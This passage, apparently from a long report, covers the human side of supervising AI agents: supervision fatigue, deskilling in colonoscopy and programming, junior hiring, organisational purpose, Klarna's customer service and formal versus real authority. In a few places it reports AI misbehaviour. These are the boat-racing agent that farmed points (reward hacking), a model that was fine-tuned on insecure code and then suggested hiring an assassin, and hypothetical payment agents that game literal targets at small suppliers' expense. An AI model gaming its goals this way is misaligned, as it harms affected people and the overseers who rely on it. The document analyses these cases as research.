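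### Workload and fatigue

Supervising agents can be demanding even when they reduce a person's workload. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 83 per cent agreed that agents reduced their workload and 72 per cent that agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required. Yet half of the developers both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Developers most often gave these ratings to reviewing code they had not written (59 per cent), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58 per cent), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57 per cent).

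The consultancy BCG and academic colleagues looked for similar strain in other occupations by surveying 1,488 American workers at large companies. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) gives the strain its name. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of AI users had experienced it at some point, which is not the share affected at any given time.

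Oversight was the most tiring way to use AI. In *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. People said they were more productive with up to three AI tools, but much less so with four or more. Among those with brain fry, 34 per cent intended to leave their employer, compared with 25 per cent of those without. The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*, based on a conversation with one of the researchers, adds that brain fry was associated with 39 per cent more major errors.

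A single survey cannot show that oversight caused any of this. The people most at risk were early adopters who used several tools or supervised several agents, and one of the researchers told Axios that many were seen as high performers. Such people may take on too much with or without AI. Rates of brain fry also varied by job. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, reports that marketing staff had the highest rate, software engineers the fourth highest, and managers and leaders a very low one. Managers may be better at delegating, or may do less close checking.

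The survey also found that workers who used AI for routine and repetitive tasks reported less burnout, though not less mental fatigue. A company that uses agents to remove dull work could therefore reduce burnout but still tire people out if it then has them supervise the agents all day.

Field research at a 200-person American technology company suggests how workers adapt to supervising AI agents. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the company for eight months, from April to December 2025 according to Willison (2026). Ye regularly observed people at work, and the study included more than 40 interviews. Willison, a programmer, finds the productivity gains from AI exhausting in his own work.

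Ye told Counts that AI had intensified work in three ways. Employees took on tasks that other people used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They sent instructions to AI during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, which removed natural breaks from the day. They also kept several pieces of work going at once, sometimes with several agents. Often nobody had asked them to do more. They enjoyed the momentum at the time, but some described feeling busier and more stretched when they looked back.

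The research covers one company and has no comparison group, so it does not show how common the pattern is or how much of it AI caused. It suggests a problem with the economists' formula for the span of control, which assumes a manager with no time to spare. If each agent needs 5 minutes of attention in every 20, one person could in theory supervise four, but would have no break and would have to switch tasks every five minutes. If fatigue makes that person slower or less careful, the practical limit is lower than four.

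Ye recommends pausing briefly before major decisions, handling non-urgent AI output in batches, and protecting time to talk with colleagues. Julie Bedard, one of the BCG researchers, told Rogelberg that companies should redesign jobs instead of adding AI to people's existing duties. Workers whose managers provided training and support reported less brain fry, but neither study tested these remedies in an experiment.

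Alibaba's experiment offers some indirect evidence for leaving part of the saved time unfilled. Its system kept each worker's number of simultaneous chats about the same, including those the agent handled. Workers given the agent therefore answered slightly fewer customers themselves at any one time, and those customers rated them higher.

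## Do supervisors keep the skills that supervision needs?

Alibaba's supervisors still answered customers themselves, so they kept practising the work they supervised. Many people who supervise agents won't get that practice. Checking an agent takes expertise that people gain mostly by doing the work, and delegation takes that work away. Bainbridge made this point about control-room operators in 1983. *Intelligent AI Delegation* applies it to AI agents, warning that people may stay accountable for results but lose the hands-on experience they need when something goes badly wrong.

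An expert who loses a skill through disuse could perhaps recover it with practice, but a beginner who starts work alongside agents may never acquire it. The harm to beginners also takes longer to show, because experienced colleagues can cover for them until those colleagues leave.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence on experts comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, and Zhou (2025) reviews its design in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared only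 examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The missed growths may therefore have been mostly less dangerous, but these counts are too small to confirm this.

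A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which affects how much they find. The patients differed too, but the later group contained more men, who have adenomas more often, and that difference should have raised detection.

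In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a milder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who get reliable prompts from AI may focus less on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. Budzyń's team replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed proper trials.

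A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

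| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower at the end than at the start (confidence interval 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher). The Polish study estimated a 31 per cent reduction, so a loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different things. The trial provides weaker evidence about beginners, because they were gaining experience throughout and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

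The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using the software. A change of habit would fit both results. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less far across the picture when the software was on, as if they were waiting for it to point something out. But people who supervise agents are in the Polish doctors' position, because they keep working with the agents. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested whether doctors could spot the software's mistakes, which is the skill a supervisor most needs.

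### Programmers learning something new

In 2026 Anthropic published a randomised trial of 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request, and the other worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

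The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the group that worked by hand averaged 67 per cent. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code fails. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The group that worked by hand made more errors, and Anthropic thinks they learned from fixing them.

Anthropic also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

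| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had code generated, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Left all the coding to the assistant | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
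| Relied on the assistant to debug and check | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven who asked only conceptual questions scored almost as well as those without AI. People who used the assistant to find and fix errors scored lowest and were the slowest. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so weaker programmers may have relied on the assistant more. The quiz came straight after the task, so it doesn't measure what participants remembered a month later. The assistant answered requests in a sidebar, whereas an agent that writes and tests the whole program leaves a learner less to do, so the loss could be greater.

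Other studies also link AI use to weaker skills, except among elite competitors. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when access was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once the help stopped. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in practice went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among users linked to the elite international competitions. Among recent entrants who reached the university competition, a bigger shift towards AI-style practice went with better results when AI was unavailable. Those contestants had already had to perform well without AI, which would have screened out people who let it replace their practice.

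*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current evidence doesn't prove that learning is suffering across whole occupations. Experiments can measure learning but involve few people, while AI companies' usage records cover millions but mostly show people using skills they already have. For example, a record of a programmer successfully directing an agent doesn't show whether the programmer is still learning.

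### A snapshot of Anthropic's staff

Some of the heaviest users of agents have noticed the problem in themselves. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them. Respondents used Claude in about 59 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 per cent. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, used answer bands of 20 percentage points, so the lowest band combines people who could delegate nothing with people who could delegate a fifth of their work. Respondents may also have interpreted "fully delegate" differently, with some probably taking it to mean no checking and others light checking.

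In the interviews, several people worried that they were losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One explained that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of irrelevant code, which gradually builds a picture of how the system works. Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer doesn't build that picture. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", something a talented junior might suggest and only an experienced person would recognise as a problem.

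Employees had also begun taking their questions to Claude first. One estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of their questions went to Claude, though about half of the staff reported no change in how they worked with colleagues. A senior engineer was sad that juniors came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. The Trio trial gives some reason to doubt that they learned faster, since a good answer can solve a problem without teaching much. Seniors also learn from juniors' questions what the juniors don't understand, and they lose that information when the questions go to Claude.

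The survey is now well out of date as a measure of delegation. Anthropic's best models at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and a year later the company estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development. The sample was also not random. Just over half of the respondents answered a post on internal channels, and the rest replied to direct messages, which had a 31 per cent response rate. Answers were not anonymous, and staff described their own skills but were not tested on them.

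### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

An organisation may run short of supervisors because it stopped hiring the people who would have become them. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, a paper for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, model this career ladder. Juniors in the model produce output and also learn by doing it, and some become seniors. Each period a share d_h of seniors and a share d_l of juniors leave, and a junior with work to do learns enough for promotion with probability q. The number of seniors stays constant when promotions replace departures, which requires

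juniors per senior = d_h / (q(1 − d_l))

Suppose that each year 10 per cent of seniors and 20 per cent of juniors leave, and 5 per cent of the remaining juniors learn enough to become seniors. The firm then needs 2.5 juniors per senior to keep the number of seniors steady. If AI doubles the rate of learning, the firm needs only 1.25. Friebel and colleagues consider this case, in which a pyramid with many juniors flattens towards a diamond. But if AI halves the rate of learning, which the Trio trial makes at least conceivable, the firm needs five juniors per senior. It would then have to hire more juniors just as AI agents make them look unnecessary.

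Productivity does not appear in the formula, so if AI only makes people more productive, the firm eventually shrinks but keeps its shape. It may go through some violent swings first. In one of the paper's simulations, AI makes seniors 73 per cent more productive and juniors 2 per cent. The model's equations then give roughly these numbers:

| Period | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 |
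| First | 41 | 1 |
| Second | 24 | 40 |
| Third | 30 | 26 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 |

At first the existing seniors can do nearly everything, so the firm almost stops employing juniors. One period later it lacks seniors and has to hire many juniors. In the simulation, 41 per cent of seniors leave each period, which would take about five years if a tenth left every year. Friebel and colleagues call the young people who look for work during the freeze a "lost cohort".

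The firms in the model plan ahead, but even when seniors promoted from within are more productive than outside hires, no firm hires extra juniors to secure its future supply of seniors. A junior's wage today exceeds the value of having one more senior later. Cheaper production can instead cause a boom in junior hiring if it raises demand enough to bring new firms into the market.

Evidence on junior hiring is mixed. Friebel and colleagues examined American job advertisements up to the end of 2025 and found that, after late 2022, more technology and finance firms advertised no junior jobs. They present this as description, not a test of the model. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used résumés covering 65 million American workers and counted firms as adopters if they advertised for people to build generative AI into the business. Junior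 employment fell sharply in those firms compared with others.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official data on jobs and pay. They too found falling early-career employment in those occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the decline. Their estimates rule out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 2 per cent. So a drop in young workers across an exposed occupation, like the one in the American payroll data, doesn't by itself show that AI adoption caused it.

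The Danish data cover chatbots and end in December 2024, so they don't show what effect agents have had since. Firms that recruit specialists to build AI into their business may also be changing more than firms that only encourage staff to use a chatbot. The cause hardly matters for future supervisors, though, because a graduate who cannot find a first job due to high interest rates misses the same practice as one whose job went to an agent.

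### Managers who stop asking around

Managers can also lose touch with the work by consulting AI instead of people. Dunham (2026), in *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?*, reports on an article in the *Academy of Management Review* by Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues. They say managers miss out on first-hand experience when they turn to a chatbot instead of brainstorming with colleagues, or ask it to solve a problem without talking to the people involved. Lindebaum argues that AI captures only knowledge that somebody has written down, while managers also rely on knowledge they have picked up from people and situations.

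Lindebaum and colleagues expect this "epistemic deskilling" mainly under time pressure. They think the reverse can also happen, because managers who know they will have to answer for a decision are more likely to think it through. Managers often face both a deadline and this accountability, so the theory needs a test of which has the stronger effect. The theory is consistent with Mintzberg's observation that managers get their information largely from conversation. For someone who supervises agents, the likely harm is failing to notice when an agent is following its instructions perfectly in a situation that has changed.

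### Skills that stop mattering

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and most no longer could. One Anthropic engineer admitted to losing programming skills but said, "I just don't need them anymore!" Another said that worrying about getting rusty assumes programming will one day go back to how it was. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar comparison with calculators and autopilot. However, Budzyń's team cites research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual flying.

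The calculator comparison does not yet fit agents, because they are not reliable enough to use without checking each result. The Trio trial tested the skills needed for that checking. Anthropic weighted its quiz towards debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because it expected the details of writing code to matter less, but the AI group still scored lower.

A stronger version of the argument is that machines will do the checking too. An automated check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. People would then need to know the subject well enough to say what they want and to recognise when they haven't got it. That may not take mastery, since intermediate users of Claude Code did nearly as well as experts. But novices did much worse, so some people would still have to learn the subject to an intermediate level.

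### Keeping people in practice

The simplest remedy is to practise without AI. Some Anthropic engineers occasionally solve problems themselves that they know Claude could solve. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of work without AI and to audit doctors' results with and without AI separately. Another letter in the same correspondence recommends sessions without AI for trainees. The Norwegian trial offers some reassurance that doctors can work unaided after a spell with AI, but it did not compare doctors who regularly practised without AI with doctors who did not.

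*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that the system that assigns an organisation's work should occasionally give people tasks that an agent could do more cheaply, to maintain their skills, and should choose juniors' tasks to suit what they need to learn next. Experts might also have to write down their reasons for a judgement, or imagine in advance how a plan could fail. The paper tests none of these suggestions. Rotation, in which supervisors return to ordinary work for a few weeks at a time, has the same rationale. Alibaba's mixed jobs were similar, but that experiment measured customers' ratings and not whether supervisors kept their skills.

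Keeping people in practice can take little staff time. At the invoice desk, a clerk matches 250 invoices a week, so giving people 100 of the 2,000 would take two-fifths of one clerk's time. If the agents also matched those 100, and the clerk worked without seeing their answers, the manager could compare the two sets to estimate the agents' error rate without anchoring. This would keep the clerk in practice, but it would not help much with the difficult exceptions unless the manager also kept some of those for a junior to attempt before an experienced colleague stepped in.

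## What does it mean to hold an organisation's purpose?

A clerk who still matches 100 invoices a week by hand can tell whether an agent has matched one correctly. Deciding whether the company ought to pay that supplier this week or next takes something else. Someone has to settle what the payments desk is for, and keep settling it as conditions change. Holding a purpose in this sense is a recurring task with four parts:

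- Saying what the organisation is for. The manager writes down that the desk pays what the company owes on the agreed terms and keeps fraudulent bills out.
- Settling conflicts between aims. Cash runs short in March, and the manager puts small suppliers ahead of large ones.
- Noticing when a target no longer serves its aim. The desk pays 99 per cent of invoices on time, but only because a query restarts the clock and the agents now query twice as many.
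- Revising the target. The manager counts the days from the invoice's first arrival, whatever queries follow.

### Facts and values

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon divided the premises of a decision into factual and value premises. Factual premises describe the world and how it responds to what people do, so evidence can in principle prove them wrong. Value premises state what is worth pursuing, and evidence alone cannot prove or refute them. "This supplier will stop deliveries if we pay 20 days late" is a factual premise. "We should not endanger a small supplier to earn a month's interest" is a value premise. An AI agent with access to the payment records may well judge the first better than the manager can. The records also show how the company has treated small suppliers, but not how it ought to treat them.

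Most working targets mix value premises with factual ones. "Pay within 30 days" combines the value premise that suppliers deserve prompt payment with the factual premise that 30 days is prompt enough. If banks cut their lending and small suppliers start running out of money after three weeks, the target is out of date even though nobody's values have changed. An agent could spot this by tracking which suppliers get into difficulty, but how much the company should spend to keep them in business is a question of values.

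People often find out what they want only when they see the options, as in the aquarium-pass experiment. So if agents handle the facts and people set the values, a manager who never looks at the facts may set the values badly.

The sociologist Philip Selznick thought efficiency was only part of a leader's concern. *Leadership in Administration* (1957) distinguishes an organisation, a tool that people can discard for a better one, from an institution, which people have come to value for its own sake. A leader of an institution defines its mission, builds that mission into its structure and staff, defends its integrity and settles conflicts between its internal groups. Selznick reserved leadership for critical decisions, those that affect the institution's character. These decisions can look technical. For example, replacing eight clerks with AI agents changes how the company will treat its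 suppliers as well as its costs.

Selznick also warned that leaders may take refuge in technique, perfecting the means while the goals stay vague. A manager who monitors match rates and processing times could easily do this. INSEAD Knowledge's *Organisations in the Age of Algorithms* adds an aim that these measures would probably miss. It describes organisations as places where people find company, autonomy and a sense of competence, as well as means of achieving goals. It warns that automation may help organisations achieve their goals while damaging their ability to meet these human needs.

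### What a written goal leaves out

Suppose the desk's 2,000 weekly invoices average $1,000 and suppliers allow 30 days for payment. Agents with the goal "minimise late payments" could prepare every invoice for payment on day 5. No payment would be late, but the company would hold about $7 million less cash while the policy lasted.

If their goal were "minimise cash out", the agents could hold every payment until day 60, which would keep about $8.6 million more in the company than paying on time. If large suppliers can charge penalties or stop deliveries, the agents would have a reason to pay them sooner and make small suppliers wait longest. A workshop that sells the company $40,000 of parts a month would wait an extra month for that money and might miss its payroll.

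A better rule would be to pay small suppliers within 10 days and everyone else on day 30. It would work until a large supplier started billing through small subsidiaries or the company itself nearly ran out of cash, and each new case like these would need another clause.

Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares these contracts to AI goals, as Hadfield and Koh do, and explains where the gaps come from. A complete contract would state the reward for every action in every situation. People cannot foresee every situation, and covering the ones they can takes time. Some conditions are also impossible to describe clearly or to prove to a court. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys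 the crop.

Developers face the same limits when they specify a reward for an AI system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game by rewarding points. It learned to circle around targets collecting points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such mistakes are routine and largely unavoidable. But sometimes the parties to a contract leave a gap deliberately, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Leaving part of an agent's goal open can make sense for the same reason, as long as somebody remains responsible for filling it in.

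Law and custom supply many of the terms that contracts leave out, without anyone discussing them. The eight clerks would not pay every bill on day 5, whatever their target, because they know the company needs its cash. Herrmann observes that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. That can stop a good rule from working, but it also lets staff soften a bad one, whereas an AI agent may apply the bad rule as written 2,000 times a week.

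The boat-racing system, however, is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. It learned only from points, while current agents learn from vast amounts of human writing and would probably understand that "minimise late payments" does not mean emptying the bank account. Crude misreadings should therefore be less common. The harder questions are those on which sensible people would disagree, such as how long a profitable company may make a small supplier wait for payment.

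Training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user with marital trouble hire an assassin. In their view, when an agent should fill a gap itself and when it should defer to a person is a design choice. An organisation that adopts an agent makes that choice too, if only by accepting the default settings.

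### Rewarding what can be counted

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a further difficulty in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Many jobs combine duties that an employer can measure with duties it cannot, and a reward for the first draws effort away from the second. In a stripped-down version of their argument, a worker chooses how many hours to spend on a measured task (t₁) and an unmeasured one (t₂) so as to maximise

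b × t₁ + s × t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Here b is the bonus earned per hour on the measured task, s is the satisfaction the worker gets per hour on the unmeasured task, and C is the burden of the total hours. Because the burden depends only on the total hours, the worker spends every hour on whichever task has the larger return. Once the bonus exceeds s, the worker spends no time on the unmeasured task. In less extreme versions of the model, the worker spends less time on it than before.

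A clerk at the invoice desk matches about six invoices an hour, so a bonus of $2 per match is worth about $12 an hour. If the clerk values an hour spent sorting out disputes with suppliers at $5, the clerk will stop doing that work, even if each hour of it saves the company $100. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus when the unmeasured work matters enough.

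An AI agent earns no bonus, but its goal can have a similar effect. If its instructions or training reward only completed matches, nothing directs it to use computing time on a supplier's complaint. A larger computing budget would not necessarily help, because the agent could use the extra time on matches too. The original problem still applies to the manager, whose bonus may depend on the agents' match rate.

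### Can others rely on the person in charge?

If measured rewards distort the work, an organisation has to rely partly on the manager to serve its purpose without a specific reward for doing so. Agency theory, which Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out in 1976, gives reasons for caution because it assumes that a manager's interests may differ from those of the owners. (An "agent" here is a person who acts for someone else, not a piece of software.) James Davis, David Schoorman and Lex Donaldson proposed an alternative in *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997), in which managers can get more satisfaction from serving the organisation than from serving themselves.

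| | Agency theory | Stewardship theory |
|---|---|---|
| What the manager wants | Personal gain, which may conflict with the owners' aims | The success of the organisation, with which the manager identifies |
| What the owners should do | Monitor the manager and tie pay to results | Give the manager discretion |
| Likely effect of close monitoring | Less self-serving behaviour | Lower motivation |
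| If a target stops serving its aim | The manager keeps meeting it if pay depends on it | The manager reports the problem and asks to change the target |

The last row applies the two theories to the task of holding a purpose. Davis and colleagues thought much depends on whether owners and managers choose the same kind of relationship. Owners are likely to regret trusting a self-interested manager. If they closely monitor a steward, they frustrate the steward and may lose the extra commitment.

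Misjudging the manager does more harm when AI agents carry out the work. A self-interested manager who wanted to delay every small supplier's payment once had to persuade eight clerks, any of whom might have objected. With agents, one instruction could be enough. But the instruction leaves a written record, which a custom among clerks may not. Owners could review these instructions from time to time without watching the manager all day, which would suit either theory fairly well.

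### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced an AI assistant into its customer service in 2024. OpenAI, which supplied the technology, published results from the first month. The assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did as much work as 700 full-time staff. Customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25 per cent. Customers were about as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff. The estimated gain in profit for 2024 was $40 million.

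About a year later, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that he also promised customers that they could always reach a person. Klarna's new scheme had recruited two freelance agents by then, and a spokesperson described the company as "very much still AI-first", though many headlines treated the change as a retreat from AI.

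Klarna had never relied on AI alone, and it kept automating while it changed what it promised customers. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna still outsourced work to a few thousand human agents, whom it hoped eventually to replace with remote freelancers. According to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, Siemiatkowski said the headlines were wrong and the use of AI in customer service was accelerating. Customer Experience Dive reports that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million.

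The first month's results covered more than cost, which makes the later admission harder to explain. Satisfaction may have fallen in a way that the average score did not show. In an invented example, two-thirds of chats are easy, and human staff score 4.5 out of 5 on easy chats and 3.6 on hard ones, for an average of 4.2. If AI takes all the easy chats and scores 4.2, it matches the old human average but does worse than people did on the same chats. With staff still scoring 3.6 on the hard chats, the average across all chats falls to 4.0. Alibaba's experiment, which compared similar chats, found lower ratings for the AI agent.

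The assistant may also have been limited in ways that a simple rating would miss. Ivanova quotes the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who tested it and found that it recited documents and quickly passed him to a person, though it did not make things up.

Siemiatkowski gives a different explanation, that cost counted for too much when Klarna organised its service. If he is right, the mistake was in what Simon calls a value premise. Better data on quality would not have solved the problem, because someone still had to decide how much quality to give up for each dollar saved. The targets could have made it worse. CX Today, a trade publication, warns that rewarding an AI service for closing conversations quickly may make it less likely to pass customers to a person when it should. Klarna's statements don't show whether this happened, and they include no figures that would let outsiders measure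 the fall in quality.

In February 2026, Siemiatkowski repeated that Klarna had focused too much on cost. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a plan for AI to provide basic service and people to provide "VIP" service, with some of Klarna's keenest customers working part-time as agents. Siemiatkowski said satisfaction scores for this service were "through the roof", but gave no numbers. He also said everyone who wanted human contact should get it. Klarna still has to choose between serving everyone who asks and serving only selected customers, because the first would need more staff.

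Klarna reported in February that its headcount had fallen by 49 per cent since 2022, and Siemiatkowski expected it to drop from more than 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030. When Klarna (2026) published its second-quarter results in August, Siemiatkowski said the company measured its progress in transaction margin dollars, roughly its revenue minus the direct costs of transactions. That figure had risen by 42 per cent in a year. A measure like this can rise while service gets worse, at least until customers leave.

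In November, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal AI assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that the assistant is open only to a small group of early users and is meant to help with returns and other routine requests. Klarna is therefore still giving AI more contact with customers, alongside its promise of human service.

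### Purpose in the middle ranks

Klarna's chief executive publicly changed the company's stated priorities, but in most large companies people much further down have to apply the priorities set at the top. *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019) used 456,666 employee surveys from 2006 to 2011 to look for a link between purpose and financial results at 429 listed companies. It measured purpose by how strongly employees agreed with four statements, such as "I'm proud to tell others I work here".

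This measure had no clear link with financial performance. But employees' answers to the wider survey showed two kinds of purposeful company. In one, a strong sense of purpose went with camaraderie among colleagues. In the other, it went with clarity, meaning that management made its expectations clear and knew where the organisation was going. Only purpose with clarity was associated with better performance. A move from the bottom tenth of scores to the top tenth was associated with a return on assets about 3.8 percentage points higher, against an average of 10 per cent.

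When Gartenberg and colleagues separated the answers by job level, they found the link among middle managers and salaried professionals, but not among senior executives, sales staff or hourly workers. They suggest that incomplete contracts explain the difference. A company can tie executives' pay to its results and often count what hourly workers do, but much of the most valuable work in between is hard to specify. Middle managers interpret strategy for their staff and pass information upwards, and a company has to trust them to do both faithfully.

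These findings are correlational, since no experiment changed anyone's sense of purpose. The companies were also not typical, because they had applied for a place on a list of the best employers. At company level, the link with return on assets disappeared after controlling for the previous year's return, so success may partly explain why employees felt as they did. The link with stock market value remained under the same test.

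Gartenberg and colleagues argue that if good results produced the sense of purpose, the link should be strongest among executives and salespeople, whose pay depends most on results. This is reasonable, but does not rule out a common cause, such as a successful product that also makes the company's direction obvious. A follow-up in ProMarket (2021) described the pattern as apparently causal, which goes further than the 2019 paper. It also reported that purpose with clarity was markedly lower in listed and private-equity companies than in other private ones, and that employees below the executive ranks accounted for most of the difference.

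The implications for companies that cut their middle ranks depend on why the link exists. If managers and professionals help by handling what nobody has written down, replacing them with agents means writing more of it down or leaving it to fewer people. If clear direction from the top helps instead, preparing instructions for agents might force executives to provide it, which could benefit the remaining staff. The survey cannot separate these explanations. It measured how strongly employees believed in their work, not how many managers a company needed, and it predates AI agents by more than a decade. Employees can also be proud of a company without having any say in how it trades off its aims.

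### Is this only target-setting?

A sceptic might say that "holding the purpose" is a flattering name for what managers have always done, which is to set targets, monitor results and adjust the targets. The sceptic might add that the name helps employers who want staff to feel promoted when their jobs have only shrunk. Research by Guiso and colleagues, which Gartenberg and colleagues cite, gives the sceptic some support because it found that the values companies advertise on their websites did not predict their results. For those who think profit is a company's only proper purpose, every other aim is just an intermediate target.

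Someone who holds a purpose can abandon a target the organisation is meeting, and accept the cost. Gartenberg and colleagues give the example of CVS, an American pharmacy chain that stopped selling cigarettes, a multibillion-dollar business, to show its commitment to customers' health. A manager responsible only for a sales target would have had no reason to do that. CVS may have expected to recover the money in other ways, and a company that never recovers such losses will fall behind its competitors. Even so, someone had to decide that the sales figures were no longer the right guide.

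The same distinction applies to much smaller decisions. The manager of the invoice desk holds part of the company's purpose if they can pay a struggling supplier early, even though this worsens the month's cash figure, and defend the decision to the finance director. The sceptic is right about the job if the manager can only adjust the agents' settings until they hit a number set by their superiors.

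## Who may give orders, and when are they legitimate?

A manager who pays a struggling supplier early needs the right to do so. Even when the company formally grants that right, the manager may depend so heavily on AI agents' figures that the agents in effect decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models the difference between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. Formal authority comes from ownership or a contract, while real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

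### Why uninformed superiors approve

In the model, a superior and a subordinate (both human) choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The subordinate recommends one, perhaps because it is good for the subordinate's career or easy to carry out. If the superior has also investigated, the superior picks whatever is best for the company. Otherwise, the superior approves the recommendation, because choosing without information could turn out far worse.

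This kind of rubber-stamping is reasonable when a superior has no information of their own. It differs from approval fatigue because the superior would still approve after reading every request with full attention.

Before the cost of the superior's time, the company can expect to gain

E × B + (1 − E) × e × a × B

Here B is the value of the best project, E is the chance that the superior knows what the projects are worth, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. On average, the subordinate's favourite project yields a fraction a of B, so a measures how closely their interests agree.

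A superior who investigates more has more control, but subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into looking for good projects. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its superiors supervise slightly too many people, because overloaded superiors cannot interfere much. A superior could in principle promise to investigate less, but subordinates would not believe the promise.

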